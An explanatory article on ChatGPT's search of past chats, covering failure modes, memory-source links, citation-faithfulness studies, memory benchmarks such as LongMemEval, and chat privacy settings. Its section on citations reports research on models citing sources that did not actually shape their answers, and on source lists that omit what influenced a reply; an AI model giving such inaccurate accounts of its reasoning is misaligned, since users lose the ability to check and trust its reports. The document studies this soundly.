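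Yesilyurt's second argument was that ChatGPT offered SEO news even though none of the cited pages mentioned SEO. SEO is Yesilyurt's field, so ChatGPT may well have picked this up from notes on past chats. However, the same offer included climate AI, which Yesilyurt had never asked about. In any case, the article appeared almost four weeks before the January update, so it can't show what the new search returns.

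OpenAI's promise of "specific details" makes it more likely that the model receives the original text of an old chat rather than a summary, because a summary short enough to be useful would omit many of those details. Users could test this fairly well by asking ChatGPT to repeat an unusual paragraph from an old chat and comparing the result with the source. If a long passage matched word for word, the model must have received the original text.

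Five 400-token passages come to 2,000 tokens, under 2% of Thinking mode's 128,000 input tokens, so even several whole chats would fit. Reading the whole chat also gives the model the messages that came after the recipe, such as one in which the user replaced the white vinegar with rice vinegar.

### Writing the answer

The model rewrites the recipe instead of copying it from the old chat, so it can still get a quantity wrong or fill a gap with general information about sauces. The user can open the source link to check the recipe against the original chat.

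In October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 in ChatGPT can begin answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and add findings as they arrive. OpenAI did not mention past chats in the announcement, but if the change applies to chat search, the first lines of a reply could appear before the model has read the old chat.

### How Claude and Gemini compare

Anthropic made the search tools in its assistant Claude easy to inspect. In *Claude Memory*, Willison (2025) asked Claude to list its tools with their original names and descriptions, and it named two for past chats. "conversation_search" looks for relevant content, and "recent_chats" fetches chats in order of time, optionally limited to those before or after a given date.

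Claude's two search tools, "conversation_search" and "recent_chats", correspond to the two kinds of question that people have put to ChatGPT. Claude would use "conversation_search" to look for a chilli sauce recipe. TechRadar's question about chats from a year ago has no topic, so Claude would need "recent_chats" with a date filter. ChatGPT evidently handles both kinds of question, but outsiders don't know whether it uses one tool or several.

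In September 2025, when ChatGPT had its notes but couldn't search past chats, Willison preferred Claude's approach because the tool calls showed exactly when and how Claude was using earlier conversations. ChatGPT's search, added in January 2026, was harder to follow. TechRadar's reviewer mentioned the "remembering" message and the sources, but not the query. Without the query, a user can't tell whether a failed search used the wrong words or the chat wasn't there.

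Google's Gemini could refer to past conversations before ChatGPT could. Tech Edition reported that Gemini gained this ability in February 2025, but did not describe how it finds those conversations.

### Where the search can go wrong

The simplest failure is that ChatGPT doesn't search past chats. If the user asks "How much vinegar goes in the chilli sauce?", the model may treat it as a general cooking question and give a sensible amount from its training, which may be close to the amount in the user's recipe. The user can guard against this by saying the recipe is in an old chat and checking whether that chat appears as a source.

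Even when the search runs, differences in wording cause trouble. The user remembers a "chilli sauce", but the old chat may have called it sambal or "that red stuff for dumplings". Embeddings help match "chilli sauce" to sambal, but they help much less with "that red stuff", which could describe many things. Adding another remembered detail, such as the dumplings, gives both kinds of search more to match.

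Similar chats are harder because the search can work well and still return the wrong one. If someone discussed four chilli sauces in separate chats in 2025, all four fit a request for "that chilli sauce recipe" almost equally well. The best reply would list the chats with their dates and ask which one the user meant. A worse reply would use the top result, and the worst would combine the chillies from one recipe with the vinegar from another.

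A search can easily miss corrections made in later chats. Suppose the April recipe called for four tablespoons of vinegar, and in June the user opened a new chat and wrote, "Last time it was too sour, so I'm halving the vinegar." That message contains neither "chilli" nor "sauce", so a search for the recipe would rank the April chat far above it, and ChatGPT would report four tablespoons. Favouring recent chats would help a little. With a 69-day half-life, a chat from mid-June has nearly twice the weight of one from mid-April, but the June message would still have to match the search reasonably well to benefit. If the user instead made the correction in the first week of January 2026, a date filter for "last year" would remove it.

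Finally, search is poorly suited to questions that need every matching chat. "Which recipes did I ask for last year?" might have 60 correct answers, and a search that returns the best 10 passages will miss most of them. OpenAI acknowledged this limit for the tool that searches connected services. According to the instructions that Yesilyurt published, the model could not list all of a user's documents and should refuse such requests. A user who needs a complete list of chats would do better to go through sidebar search results by hand.

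## What the source links show

ChatGPT's search can bring up the wrong sauce recipe or miss a later correction, and the reply may sound as confident as a correct one. Users can check by opening the old chat from the Sources panel under the reply and comparing the quantities.

The user may have changed the amount of vinegar a few messages later, so it helps to read the old chat to the end. OpenAI has not said whether a link opens the chat at the relevant message, so the user may have to search for it in a long chat. Since June 2026, the web version can show a table of contents for conversations with more than five responses.

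### What OpenAI added in May 2026

The January links covered only past chats, and only for Plus and Pro users. On 5 May 2026 OpenAI expanded the list, named it "memory sources" and began releasing it on all consumer plans, starting with the web. The list can also include saved memories and custom instructions, which are standing directions the user writes for ChatGPT. Some Plus and Pro users may also see files from their ChatGPT library and messages from a connected Gmail account.

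Memory sources can also appear when the user has not asked about the past. In a demonstration in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the post that introduced a new default model, a user asks for a new tea place to try. ChatGPT bases its suggestions on the user's frequent visits to Asha Tea House. The user could look in Sources to find out how ChatGPT knew about those visits.

Users can open a past chat, file or email from the list, correct or delete a saved memory, and delete a chat. They can also mark an item as not relevant, but OpenAI's help article doesn't explain what this does. Marking the chat about the stained shirt as not relevant, for example, might keep it out of later answers or might only send feedback to OpenAI.

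ChatGPT leaves the list out when a user shares a conversation. This protects the user's privacy, since a list of other chats could reveal a medical problem or a job search. A friend who receives the recipe through a shared link therefore can't see which old chat it came from.

### Two statements that seem to conflict

In January, OpenAI wrote, "Any past chat used to answer your question now appears as a source". In May, it wrote that memory sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response". In its post on GPT-5.5 Instant, it explained that the list may show some of the most relevant past chats instead of all those that ChatGPT "searched and referenced". Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) described the list as showing "some of the context" behind an answer.

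Both statements could be true if "used" has a narrow meaning. If the search returns ten chats and the model takes the recipe from one of them, a list with one link would include every chat used for the answer but leave out the other nine. This reading is a little strained, because most people would say that ChatGPT "used" any chat it "referenced."

The two statements also cover different kinds of answers. The January note was about questions whose answer is in a particular old chat. The May statement covers any personalised response, including a dinner suggestion that draws on the background notes. A single entry in those notes, such as a liking for hot food, might come from 30 chats, and the January note did not promise to link to all of them.

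OpenAI may also have changed the list in May, in which case the January sentence describes an earlier version. OpenAI has not withdrawn that sentence, but release notes record what was true on a given date, and OpenAI's help article still had the weaker wording in October 2026. It is safer to rely on the weaker wording and assume that ChatGPT may have used a chat even if it is missing from the list.

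OpenAI has not explained how it compiles the list, how it decides which chats are most relevant or how many it will show. VentureBeat called the list "model-reported context", which would mean that the model generates it, but gave no evidence for this. If so, the list might include chats that fit the answer but did not inform it. The ChatGPT software could instead compile the list from the search results it gives the model, which might include chats that the model read but did not use.

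VentureBeat was mainly concerned about companies, because any logs they keep of what a model retrieved might not match the memory sources ChatGPT lists. Malcolm Harkins of the security company HiddenLayer told VentureBeat that memory sources were "directionally useful but insufficient on its own" for enterprises. The same is true for someone checking a recipe, though much less is at stake.

### What a link can establish

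Suppose ChatGPT answers that the sauce needs four tablespoons of vinegar, and Sources lists only the April chat. A reader can ask three separate questions about that link.

**Does the April chat contain the claim?** The user can settle this by reading it.

**Did the April chat influence the answer?** Reading the chat can't settle this, because four tablespoons is a plausible amount that the model could have produced from its training. One rough test is to ask how much vinegar goes in a chilli sauce in a temporary chat, which by default doesn't use memory. If ChatGPT repeatedly suggests two tablespoons there and four in regular chats, memory is probably the cause. Unusual details are better evidence, such as a spoonful of peanut butter in both the old recipe and the new answer, because the model is unlikely to produce them without memory.

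Something other than the linked chat can also influence an answer. Suppose the April recipe uses honey, but the new answer uses maple syrup because of a saved memory that the user has since become vegan. If Sources doesn't show that memory, the user sees only that the answer differs from the linked chat, and may mistake a sensible substitution for an error.

### Measuring citations

Researchers usually measure whether sources support an answer with two figures, citation precision and citation recall. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe precision as the average correctness of the citations and recall as the share of statements with accurate citations. (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation.) For a list of links like ChatGPT's, the two figures are roughly:

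citation precision = links that support at least one claim / all links

citation recall = claims that at least one link supports / all claims

Suppose ChatGPT makes five claims about the sauce and lists four chats: the April recipe, a May chat about a dinner party, the November chat about the stained shirt and a chat about salsa.

| Claim in the answer | What the linked chats contain | Supported? |
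|---|---|---|
| It takes 200 grams of red chillies | The same amount, in the April chat | Yes |
| It takes four tablespoons of vinegar | The same amount, in the April chat | Yes |
| It simmers for 20 minutes | 10 minutes, in the April chat | No |
| The user served it at a dinner party | The party menu, in the May chat | Yes |
| It keeps for two months in the fridge | Nothing about storage | No |

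Two of the four links support a claim, so precision is 50%. Three of the five claims have support, so recall is 60%.

If ChatGPT listed only the most relevant chat, the April recipe, precision would rise to 100% but recall would fall to 40%, because the user would have no link for the dinner party. A shorter list can therefore look more accurate while leaving the user less able to check the answer.

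This example favors ChatGPT because it counts a claim as supported if any chat on the list supports it. Studies often score each citation against the sentence it follows, but ChatGPT's panel covers the whole reply, so the user has to work out which chat supports which claim. Neither figure measures what influenced the reply, so both would stay the same if a memory about the user's diet had shaped it without appearing in the panel.

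### How often the sources support the claims

Researchers have mostly tested tools that cite web pages, and their results vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit that included web search with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, found citation accuracy of 40% to 68% for three AI search engines. OpenAI has since retired both models from ChatGPT. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier test with higher scores, 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes long reports from web sources, and 94% for Claude with search. It also cites a test on 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search tool Perplexity, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests used different tasks and scoring methods, so these figures can't be used to rank the products.

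A link can open and lead to a page on the right subject without supporting the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on whether their links worked, whether the pages were relevant and whether the facts matched. The models did worst on the facts, and their factual accuracy fell as they searched more deeply, while their scores for working links and relevance stayed stable. A user who opens the April chat and sees that it is about chilli sauce has confirmed only that it is relevant, and still needs to find the amount of vinegar.

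Some errors arise when one model passes information to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares this to a game of telephone and traces each citation error to the step that introduced it. Changes based on this analysis raised citation recall by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7 points. The tool name reported by Tibor Blaho might suggest that ChatGPT's chat search contains a second model. If it does, errors could arise in the same way.

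### Whether citations reflect what the model used

A model can also answer from its training and then cite a source that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They call a citation "faithful" only if its source supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it.

Researchers tested Command R+, a large model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a phrase from its answer, usually two to four tokens long, added it to the end of a different passage and asked again. Because the phrase had no factual context, they reasoned that a faithful model should not cite it.

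When the model repeated its earlier statement, it cited the altered passage 57% of the time if it had previously judged that passage relevant but not cited it. The figure was 12% when the researchers added the phrase to a random document.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, with 1,999 questions. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from its answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

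This happened for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9% on a set with web text. These rates are lower than 57% partly because Khan and Bhuyan included cases where the model did not repeat its statement. Counting Wallat and colleagues' results the same way would lower their 57% to about 36% to 40%. The models and added phrases also differed.

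Khan and Bhuyan also checked what the model would have cited without the added words. This mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited all of these passages before the change and 79% to 90% of them after it. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for passages of this kind but did not make this check, so their figure is hard to interpret.

Some of the moved citations may have been faithful. Once the researchers had added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the cartoon summary, the summary did contain those words, and the model had instructions to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applied, so the true rate of unfaithful citations in their test could be lower.

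They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. Two of the agents had about the same rate of moved citations as the original model, and the third was 3 percentage points worse on web text. The test could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, and the agents worked from fixed passages instead of searching. Still, the results suggest that OpenAI could make ChatGPT better at recalling details without making its links more faithful.

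van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to see how it decides to cite. They gave it simple factual questions, each once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how this changed its tendency to start a citation.

The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. Its internal representation of the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected. When they made the components that promote citing 20% stronger, the model added over 90% of the citations it had missed, and its answers hardly changed. Citing and answering can therefore be partly separate, at least in this small model on one-fact questions.

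None of these studies tested ChatGPT's links to past chats, and no other published study seems to have done so. Dash and colleagues studied ChatGPT itself, but they compared its saved memories with what users had said.

The results may carry over poorly, because a model's training usually can't supply the contents of a private chat. Training may supply who played the Joker, but the peanut butter has to come from somewhere in the user's history. Post-rationalisation is a bigger worry for ordinary details that a model could easily guess, such as the vinegar. The studies also concern citations that a model writes itself, so they would be less relevant if OpenAI's software compiles the list of sources.

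### When the old answer was wrong

Suppose ChatGPT wrote in April that the sauce would keep for six months in a cupboard. In January it repeats this and links to the April chat. That chat contains the claim and was the only thing that influenced the answer, so precision and recall are both 100%, even if the storage advice was wrong to begin with.

Older chats may contain more of these mistakes, because earlier models wrote them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated (made-up) claims than the previous default model on prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. ChatGPT can therefore retrieve an old reply and repeat an error that the current model might not have made.

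It helps to check who wrote the relevant message in the old chat. If the user typed in a grandmother's recipe, the message is a good record of what the user entered. If ChatGPT said how long the dish keeps, the link shows only that ChatGPT gave the same advice before, and the user should check that advice against food safety guidance.

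## How accurately ChatGPT recalls past chats

A source link lets a user check one answer, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT recalls past chats correctly. OpenAI said in its January release note that ChatGPT finds details "more reliably" but gave no accuracy figure, so the claim could mean a rise from 10% to 40% or from 85% to 95%.

TechRadar's launch-day trial shows that the search can work, but it involved only one user and one broad question. The reviewer asked ChatGPT what they had been asking it a year earlier, so almost any real chat from that time would have been a good answer, and they had no list of old chats to check for what it missed. The reviewer also wrote that ChatGPT had "a good chance" of finding a year-old chilli sauce recipe, but did not report asking for one. Measuring accuracy requires asking many questions with known answers.

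### OpenAI's scores for the whole memory system

OpenAI did report accuracy figures in June 2026, when it released the new version of dreaming. It tested its three aims for memory separately.

OpenAI tested factual recall with prompts that the model could answer well only if it knew something about the user, and rewarded responses that used the fact correctly. It tested whether the model followed preferences by checking, for example, that a vegetarian who asked for meal ideas got vegetarian ones. To test whether memory stayed current, OpenAI used prompts whose correct answer changes over time, such as a request for takeaway food after a trip has ended.

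Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gave the scores for 2025 and 2026, and The Decoder added two for 2024.

| Measure | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and the first version of dreaming | 2026: new version of dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
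| Staying current | Not given by either outlet | 52.2% | 75.1% |

ChatGPT failed about one in three recall prompts with the 2025 system and about one in six with the 2026 system. The 2026 system still failed a quarter of the prompts OpenAI used to test whether ChatGPT notices that something it remembers is out of date. Windows Report called that measure "long-term accuracy", which could be mistaken for the ability to remember old chats.

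None of the scores measures chat search alone, because OpenAI compared three versions of the whole memory system. Its post doesn't mention the January search, so it's unclear whether the search was on during the tests or contributed to the 2026 scores. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the same model answered the prompts in all three versions, so part of the improvement could come from better models.

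The prompts also differ from the questions people ask when they search their chats. The prompts depend on lasting facts that the background notes are meant to keep, such as which camera someone owns, while chat search is for one-off details, such as which vinegar a recipe used.

### An outside test from summer 2026

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT and four other assistants in June and July 2026. It was a privacy study of what the assistants stored about people, but its method also measures recall.

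The researchers invented two people and gave each one 83 personal facts, from a favourite food to a passport number. They chose plausible values that were too rare for an assistant to guess. They then worked the facts into ordinary conversations, with typing errors, on subjects such as job applications and health. They did not ask the assistant to remember anything, but later asked it about each fact directly.

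In the main test of stored memory, the researchers deleted the chats but kept whatever else ChatGPT had stored. ChatGPT gave the correct fact in 35.0% of its answers to direct questions, compared with 24.8% for Copilot, 10.3% for Gemini and 10.1% for Claude. When the researchers had pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this", ChatGPT's rate rose to 45.5%.

ChatGPT had kept far more than 35% of the facts, however. When the researchers repeated their questions and also checked the visible list of memories, 67 of the 83 facts (80.7%) turned up at least once. Direct questions alone brought out about 71% at least once. Part of the gap may come from facts that ChatGPT stored for one invented person and not the other. But the gap also suggests that ChatGPT can recall a fact on one attempt and miss it on the next, so a user who gets no answer has some reason to ask again.

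The 35.0% figure is not a good measure of how well the January search works. The researchers had deleted the chats, so the search had nothing to find, and they used Free accounts, which the January update did not cover. Many of the facts were also sensitive, so ChatGPT may have avoided repeating them. When the researchers used prompts designed to extract the facts, ChatGPT withheld them 77.3% of the time before the chats were deleted and 59.3% of the time afterward. If ChatGPT had simply lost the facts, it should not have withheld them more often when the chats were still available.

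### What the 2024 test of ChatGPT measured

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an older test, more closely resembled looking for a detail in a past chat, though ChatGPT had no chat search at the time. It contains 500 questions about long chat histories, and researchers still use them widely.

To write the questions, the researchers listed 164 features of a person's life, such as pets, commuting and favourite shops, and had a language model invent background stories about these features. The model also proposed questions, but they rejected about 95% of these and rewrote most of the rest.

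The researchers then hid the answers in simulated chats. A model playing the user had to mention each fact indirectly. For example, a user who had just bought a car would ask for help with car insurance. They edited about 70% of these chats by hand and mixed them with unrelated ones. The shorter version of the test has about 115,000 tokens of chat for each question, and the longer one has 500 chats with about 1.5 million tokens.

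There are seven types of question. The examples below adapt them to the person with the chilli sauce.

| Type | What the assistant must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-session user | Recall something the user mentioned | "Where did I buy the chillies?" |
| Single-session assistant | Recall something from its own reply | "How much vinegar did you suggest?" |
| Single-session preference | Use what it knows about the user's tastes | "Suggest a dip for Saturday" |
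| Multi-session | Combine details from several chats | "How many sauces have I made?" |
| Knowledge update | Give the latest version of a changed fact | "How much vinegar do I use now?" |
| Temporal reasoning | Work with dates and intervals | "How long after the party did I make the salsa?" |
| Abstention | Recognise that the user never discussed the subject | "What did I say about the mango chutney?" |

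In August 2024, five people tested ChatGPT by hand on 97 of the questions. For each question, they typed in three to six chats, asked the question in a new chat, and then cleared ChatGPT's memory.

ChatGPT correctly answered 57.7% of 97 questions about past chats with GPT-4o and 71.1% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o scored 91.8% when it was given the full text of the chats, so most of its errors came from the memory feature rather than the difficulty of the questions. ChatGPT usually saved the right fact at first but often lost part of it when it later rewrote its memories to save space. Scores were lower on questions that combined several chats, at 44.1% for GPT-4o and 64.7% for GPT-4o mini. It is odd that the smaller model did better, though with so few questions, part of its lead could be chance.

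These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, ChatGPT could draw only on its list of saved memories, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The testers also left out questions about the assistant's own replies, because ChatGPT remembered nothing it had said. Those questions matter most for finding an old recipe. The early version of the test they used had no abstention questions either.

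Wu and colleagues also compared ways of building a memory system, and these results are more relevant to chat search. GPT-4o answered 87.0% of questions correctly when given only the chats that contained the answer, but 60.6% when given the whole 115,000-token history. A model with a large context window can therefore still benefit from a search that picks out the right chats.

For most questions, the system did worse when it stored summaries or extracted facts instead of the original messages. For questions involving dates, limiting the search to the period the user asked about improved retrieval by 7% to 11% on average. This worked only when a strong model chose the dates, because a small Llama model often invented dates or missed clues about them.

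### Newer benchmarks

Researchers have published many memory tests since then, mostly of systems they can run themselves. ChatGPT's memory isn't available through the interface that OpenAI sells to programmers, so to test it, Jarin and colleagues had to write software that operated the assistants' websites. Collecting their data took about 400 hours.

Published LongMemEval scores for memory systems range from 68% to 85%, according to *Beyond Recall* (2026). These aren't scores for ChatGPT, and they vary with the model and the version of the test. *Memanto* (2026) cautions that as context windows grow, such scores depend more on the model's reasoning and less on its memory design. ChatGPT's Thinking mode accepts 128,000 input tokens, enough to hold one of the shorter LongMemEval histories or a 100,000-token dialogue from BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions used in *Mitigating Provenance-Role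 Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026).

Some of the new tests focus on facts that change. *AMemGym* (2026) simulates 20 users, with 10 questions for each, and repeats the questions as the users' circumstances change, so a correct answer can later become wrong. In *MemLens* (2026), a fact changes four times, and the system has to answer from the final version. The same problem arises when a user has changed the amount of vinegar in a sauce several times.

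MemLens also tests dates by asking the system to put events in order, compare two periods or give the date of an event. It has 789 questions and mixes text with images. *Chronos* (2026) argues that neither of the two main memory benchmarks shows how much a system gains from recording dates explicitly.

Only 30 of LongMemEval's 500 questions were about things the user never discussed. Such questions matter because an assistant that always answers will get some questions right by luck and will never admit that it found nothing. *EngramaBench* (2026) tests whether a system declines to answer questions about invented events, and more than a quarter of its 150 questions are adversarial.

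LongMemEval's filler chats avoid contradicting the answer, and many have nothing to do with it, so the right chat is easier to find than it would be among similar ones. *UTILMEM* (2026) adds whole conversations that share words and subjects with the right ones but don't help with the request, which is closer to the history of someone who has discussed four chilli sauces.

*LongMemEval-V2* (2026), the successor to LongMemEval, has 451 questions about whether software agents learn from using websites, rather than about personal chats. Its results will therefore be of little use for judging how well ChatGPT recalls something like a recipe from a past chat.

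### Asking directly makes a large difference

In all these tests, the wording of a request can matter as much as the quality of the memory. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) studied this with 40 people who kept a diary with an AI companion from November 2025 to February 2026. The companion ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and the researchers varied how much of the earlier conversations it received.

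On questions from existing benchmarks, the model scored 19.7% with only a summary of past conversations and 70.1% with every earlier message. This is good evidence that summaries lose details people later ask about, though the model was small.

The researchers then found 72 moments when a user referred to an earlier conversation. One user planned to relax with the music the companion had recommended. The companion replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind, without mentioning any of the music. When the researchers gave the same model the same conversations and asked which artists it had recommended, it named them.

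Across the 72 moments, the model answered 78.8% of direct questions correctly but mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts in its natural replies. The 7.9% understates its performance, because a good reply about relaxing music doesn't need to list every artist. On a looser measure, 22.2% of replies showed any memory of the subject, which is still low. Sumida and colleagues also found a gap with stronger models.

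The January update is for people who ask for a past detail, which is easier for ChatGPT to handle than a message that only hints at one. "What was the chilli sauce recipe you gave me last year?" is therefore more likely to work than "I'm making that sauce again tonight." OpenAI's 82.8% can't be compared with the 78.8% here because OpenAI tested whether the model used a relevant fact without being asked for it, while the MemUse questions asked for the fact directly.

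### How errors combine

Chat search can fail at several points, so it can be much less accurate as a whole than any of its steps. Suppose ChatGPT searches when it should 95% of the time, finds the right chat in 90% of those searches, and reads that chat correctly 95% of the time. These rates are made up, since OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. The overall success rate would be:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.812, or about 81%

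| Step | Success rate | Questions still on track, out of 1,000 | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching when needed | 95% | 950 | 50 |
| Finding the right chat | 90% | 855 | 95 |
| Reading it correctly | 95% | 812 | 43 |

Half of the failures happen because ChatGPT finds the wrong chat. Always finding the right one would raise overall accuracy to about 90%, while always reading the chats it finds correctly would raise it only to about 86%.

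The success rate is lower for questions that need several chats. If the answer depends on details from three chats, and ChatGPT has to find and read each one separately, the rate falls to 0.95 × (0.90 × 0.95)³, or about 59%. This could help explain why ChatGPT did so badly on multi-session questions in 2024, although its memory worked differently then.

The multiplication is only approximate, because the steps affect one another. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the top five chats contained 73.2% of the evidence needed, and GPT-4o answered 71.4% of the questions correctly. With the top ten chats, the share of evidence rose to 86.2%, but accuracy fell to 70.0%. The extra chats also added irrelevant text, and the model used the evidence less effectively.

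ChatGPT can also answer correctly when a step fails, since it may know the fact from its background notes or guess it. A single accuracy score can't distinguish these cases from real recall. *MemOps* (2026) tries to address this by checking separately whether a system detects, carries out and applies each change to its memory.

### A test that users can run

A Plus or Pro user could measure ChatGPT's recall by mentioning 100 details in ordinary chats, then later asking about those details and about 50 things they never discussed. An account with a few years of chats is a better test than a new one, because searching thousands of chats is harder than searching 100.

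| Group | Questions | What the user plants | What to ask later |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own details | 30 | "I paid £37 for a stone mortar" | "How much did my mortar cost?" |
| ChatGPT's replies | 30 | A request for a recipe, with a note of one unusual quantity in the reply | "How much tamarind was in that recipe?" |
| Changed facts | 20 | A paint colour in one chat and a different choice in a later chat | "Which colour did I settle on?" |
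| Dates | 20 | A question about repairing a bicycle chain | "Which week did I ask about my bicycle chain?" |
| Never discussed | 50 | Nothing | "Which hotel did I choose in Porto?" |

The details used to test recall should be hard to guess, and the user should never ask ChatGPT to remember them. It is best to put each one in a separate chat, spread the chats over several weeks and keep the correct answers in a file outside ChatGPT. A few similar chats, such as one about a wooden mortar with a different price, would make the test more realistic. Asking some of the questions in a temporary chat will show whether the details are too easy to guess.

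The user should wait at least a week, then ask all 150 questions in random order, each once and in a new chat. Repeating a question would spoil the test, because the first attempt becomes a past chat too. If ChatGPT invents a hotel in Porto, a later search might find that answer and treat it as something the user had discussed.

For each question, the user should record whether the answer was right, wrong or "not found", and which chats appeared under Sources. An answer with no source may mean that ChatGPT didn't search or that it relied on its notes. A link to the wrong chat suggests a retrieval error. If the link is to the right chat but the price is wrong, that suggests ChatGPT misread the chat.

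The two sets of questions need separate scores because a combined score would give 33% to an assistant that remembered nothing. If it always answered "I can't find that", it would get all 50 questions about things never discussed right and all the others wrong.

Suppose ChatGPT finds 90 of the 100 details. Another 100 details of the same kind might give 86 or 93, so the result needs a margin of error. A common choice is the Wilson interval:

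[ p + z² / (2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p) / n + z² / (4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z² / n )

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. Across many such tests, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions the user asked, not for planted details being easier or harder to find than the things people really look for.

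| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 90 of 100 details found | 83% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 details found | 71% to 87% |
| 18 of 20 changed facts correct | 70% to 97% |
| 5 of 50 never-discussed answers made up | 4% to 21% |
| 0 of 50 never-discussed answers made up | 0% to 7% |

With 100 details, a user could tell a good search from a poor one, but if accuracy truly rose from 80% to 90%, the user could only just distinguish the change from chance. With the groups of 20, the user could detect only large differences, for example if ChatGPT handled dates well but nearly always gave the old version of a changed fact. Even if ChatGPT made up no answers to the 50 questions about things never discussed, it could still make up an answer to such questions one time in 20.

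The test measures ChatGPT only as it is on the day of the test. When the memory update arrived in January, the current models were the GPT-5.2 models, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. OpenAI removed them from ChatGPT in June 2026, so nobody can now retest the original combination of model and search there. That combination also changed in its first weeks, because on 4 February OpenAI restored GPT-5.2's Extended thinking time after accidentally shortening it on 10 January. Anyone who runs the test should record the date, model and thinking setting with the score.

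## Which chats can be searched, and how to remove them

A recall test is meaningful only if ChatGPT can search the chats that contain the answers. If a user planted all 100 details in a project with separate memory, then asked about them outside that project, ChatGPT would find none of them, however good its search was. Access depends on the kind of chat and the user's settings. OpenAI changed the rules for temporary chats, projects and locked chats between August and October 2026.

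The table assumes that the user has memory turned on.

| Kind of chat | Can ChatGPT use it in other chats? | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Yes | |
| Archived | Probably yes | |
| Temporary | No, unless the user saves it | Since 27 August, it can use existing memories, and the user can save it |
| In a project with default memory | Yes on most plans; on Enterprise and Edu, only within the project | |
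| In a project with project-only memory | Only within the project | Since 14 August, users can switch an existing project to or from this setting |
| Locked | New messages can inform only other locked chats | OpenAI introduced locked chats on 20 October |
| Deleted | No, but a saved memory from it can remain | |

Archiving a chat doesn't delete it. According to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, the chat stays in the account, along with any data it contains from connected apps. OpenAI doesn't say outright that ChatGPT searches archived chats, but it tells users who want ChatGPT to forget something to remove it from "regular and archived chats", which suggests that ChatGPT can search both.

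### Temporary chats

A temporary chat stays out of the history, so neither ChatGPT nor the user can find it later. On 27 August 2026, OpenAI began releasing two new options for these chats. One is a personalised temporary chat, which can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins but doesn't create new memories. The user must choose this option before sending the first message and can't change it afterwards.

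The user can also save a temporary chat. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that this turns it into a regular chat, even if it began without personalisation. ChatGPT can then use the whole conversation in later answers.

OpenAI has given conflicting accounts of whether temporary chats are personalised by default. In its August release note, it wrote that they are not personalised unless the user chooses this. *Projects in ChatGPT*, a help page OpenAI updated after that note, states that personalisation is on by default and that ChatGPT remembers the user's last choice. OpenAI may have changed the default in between. Selecting "Unpersonalized" is therefore safer than relying on the default for anyone using a temporary chat to check whether memory shaped an answer.

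### Projects

A project keeps related chats, files and instructions together. On most plans, chats inside a project with default memory can draw on chats outside it, and vice versa. Project-only memory prevents both and keeps the user's saved memories out of the project.

When OpenAI introduced project-only memory on 22 August 2025, users could choose it only while creating a project. Since 14 August 2026, they have been able to change the setting on an existing project, although the change can take a few hours. When a user switches a project to project-only memory, OpenAI removes the project's existing information from the memory that other chats use.

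Shared projects always have project-only memory. This keeps one member's private history out of answers that other members can read. No one can reverse the setting, even when only one member remains.

Limiting ChatGPT's memory to a single project is hard. On accounts with separate memory controls, project-only memory works only if reference chat history is on (except on Enterprise), and that setting also lets ChatGPT use regular chats. No global setting makes every project project-only.

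OpenAI sets stricter limits on Enterprise and Edu plans, where ordinary chats can't refer to other chats and chats in a project can refer only to others in the same project. Ordinary chats can still use memory, so ChatGPT might know about a user's garlic allergy but be unable to look up a sauce recipe from an earlier chat.

### Locked chats

Locked chats are for people who share a screen or a device. A locked chat stays in the account but disappears from the regular history, pinned chats and sidebar search. The user opens it with a four-digit PIN or the phone's unlocking method. OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT* says that locking doesn't add end-to-end encryption or change how long OpenAI keeps the chat.

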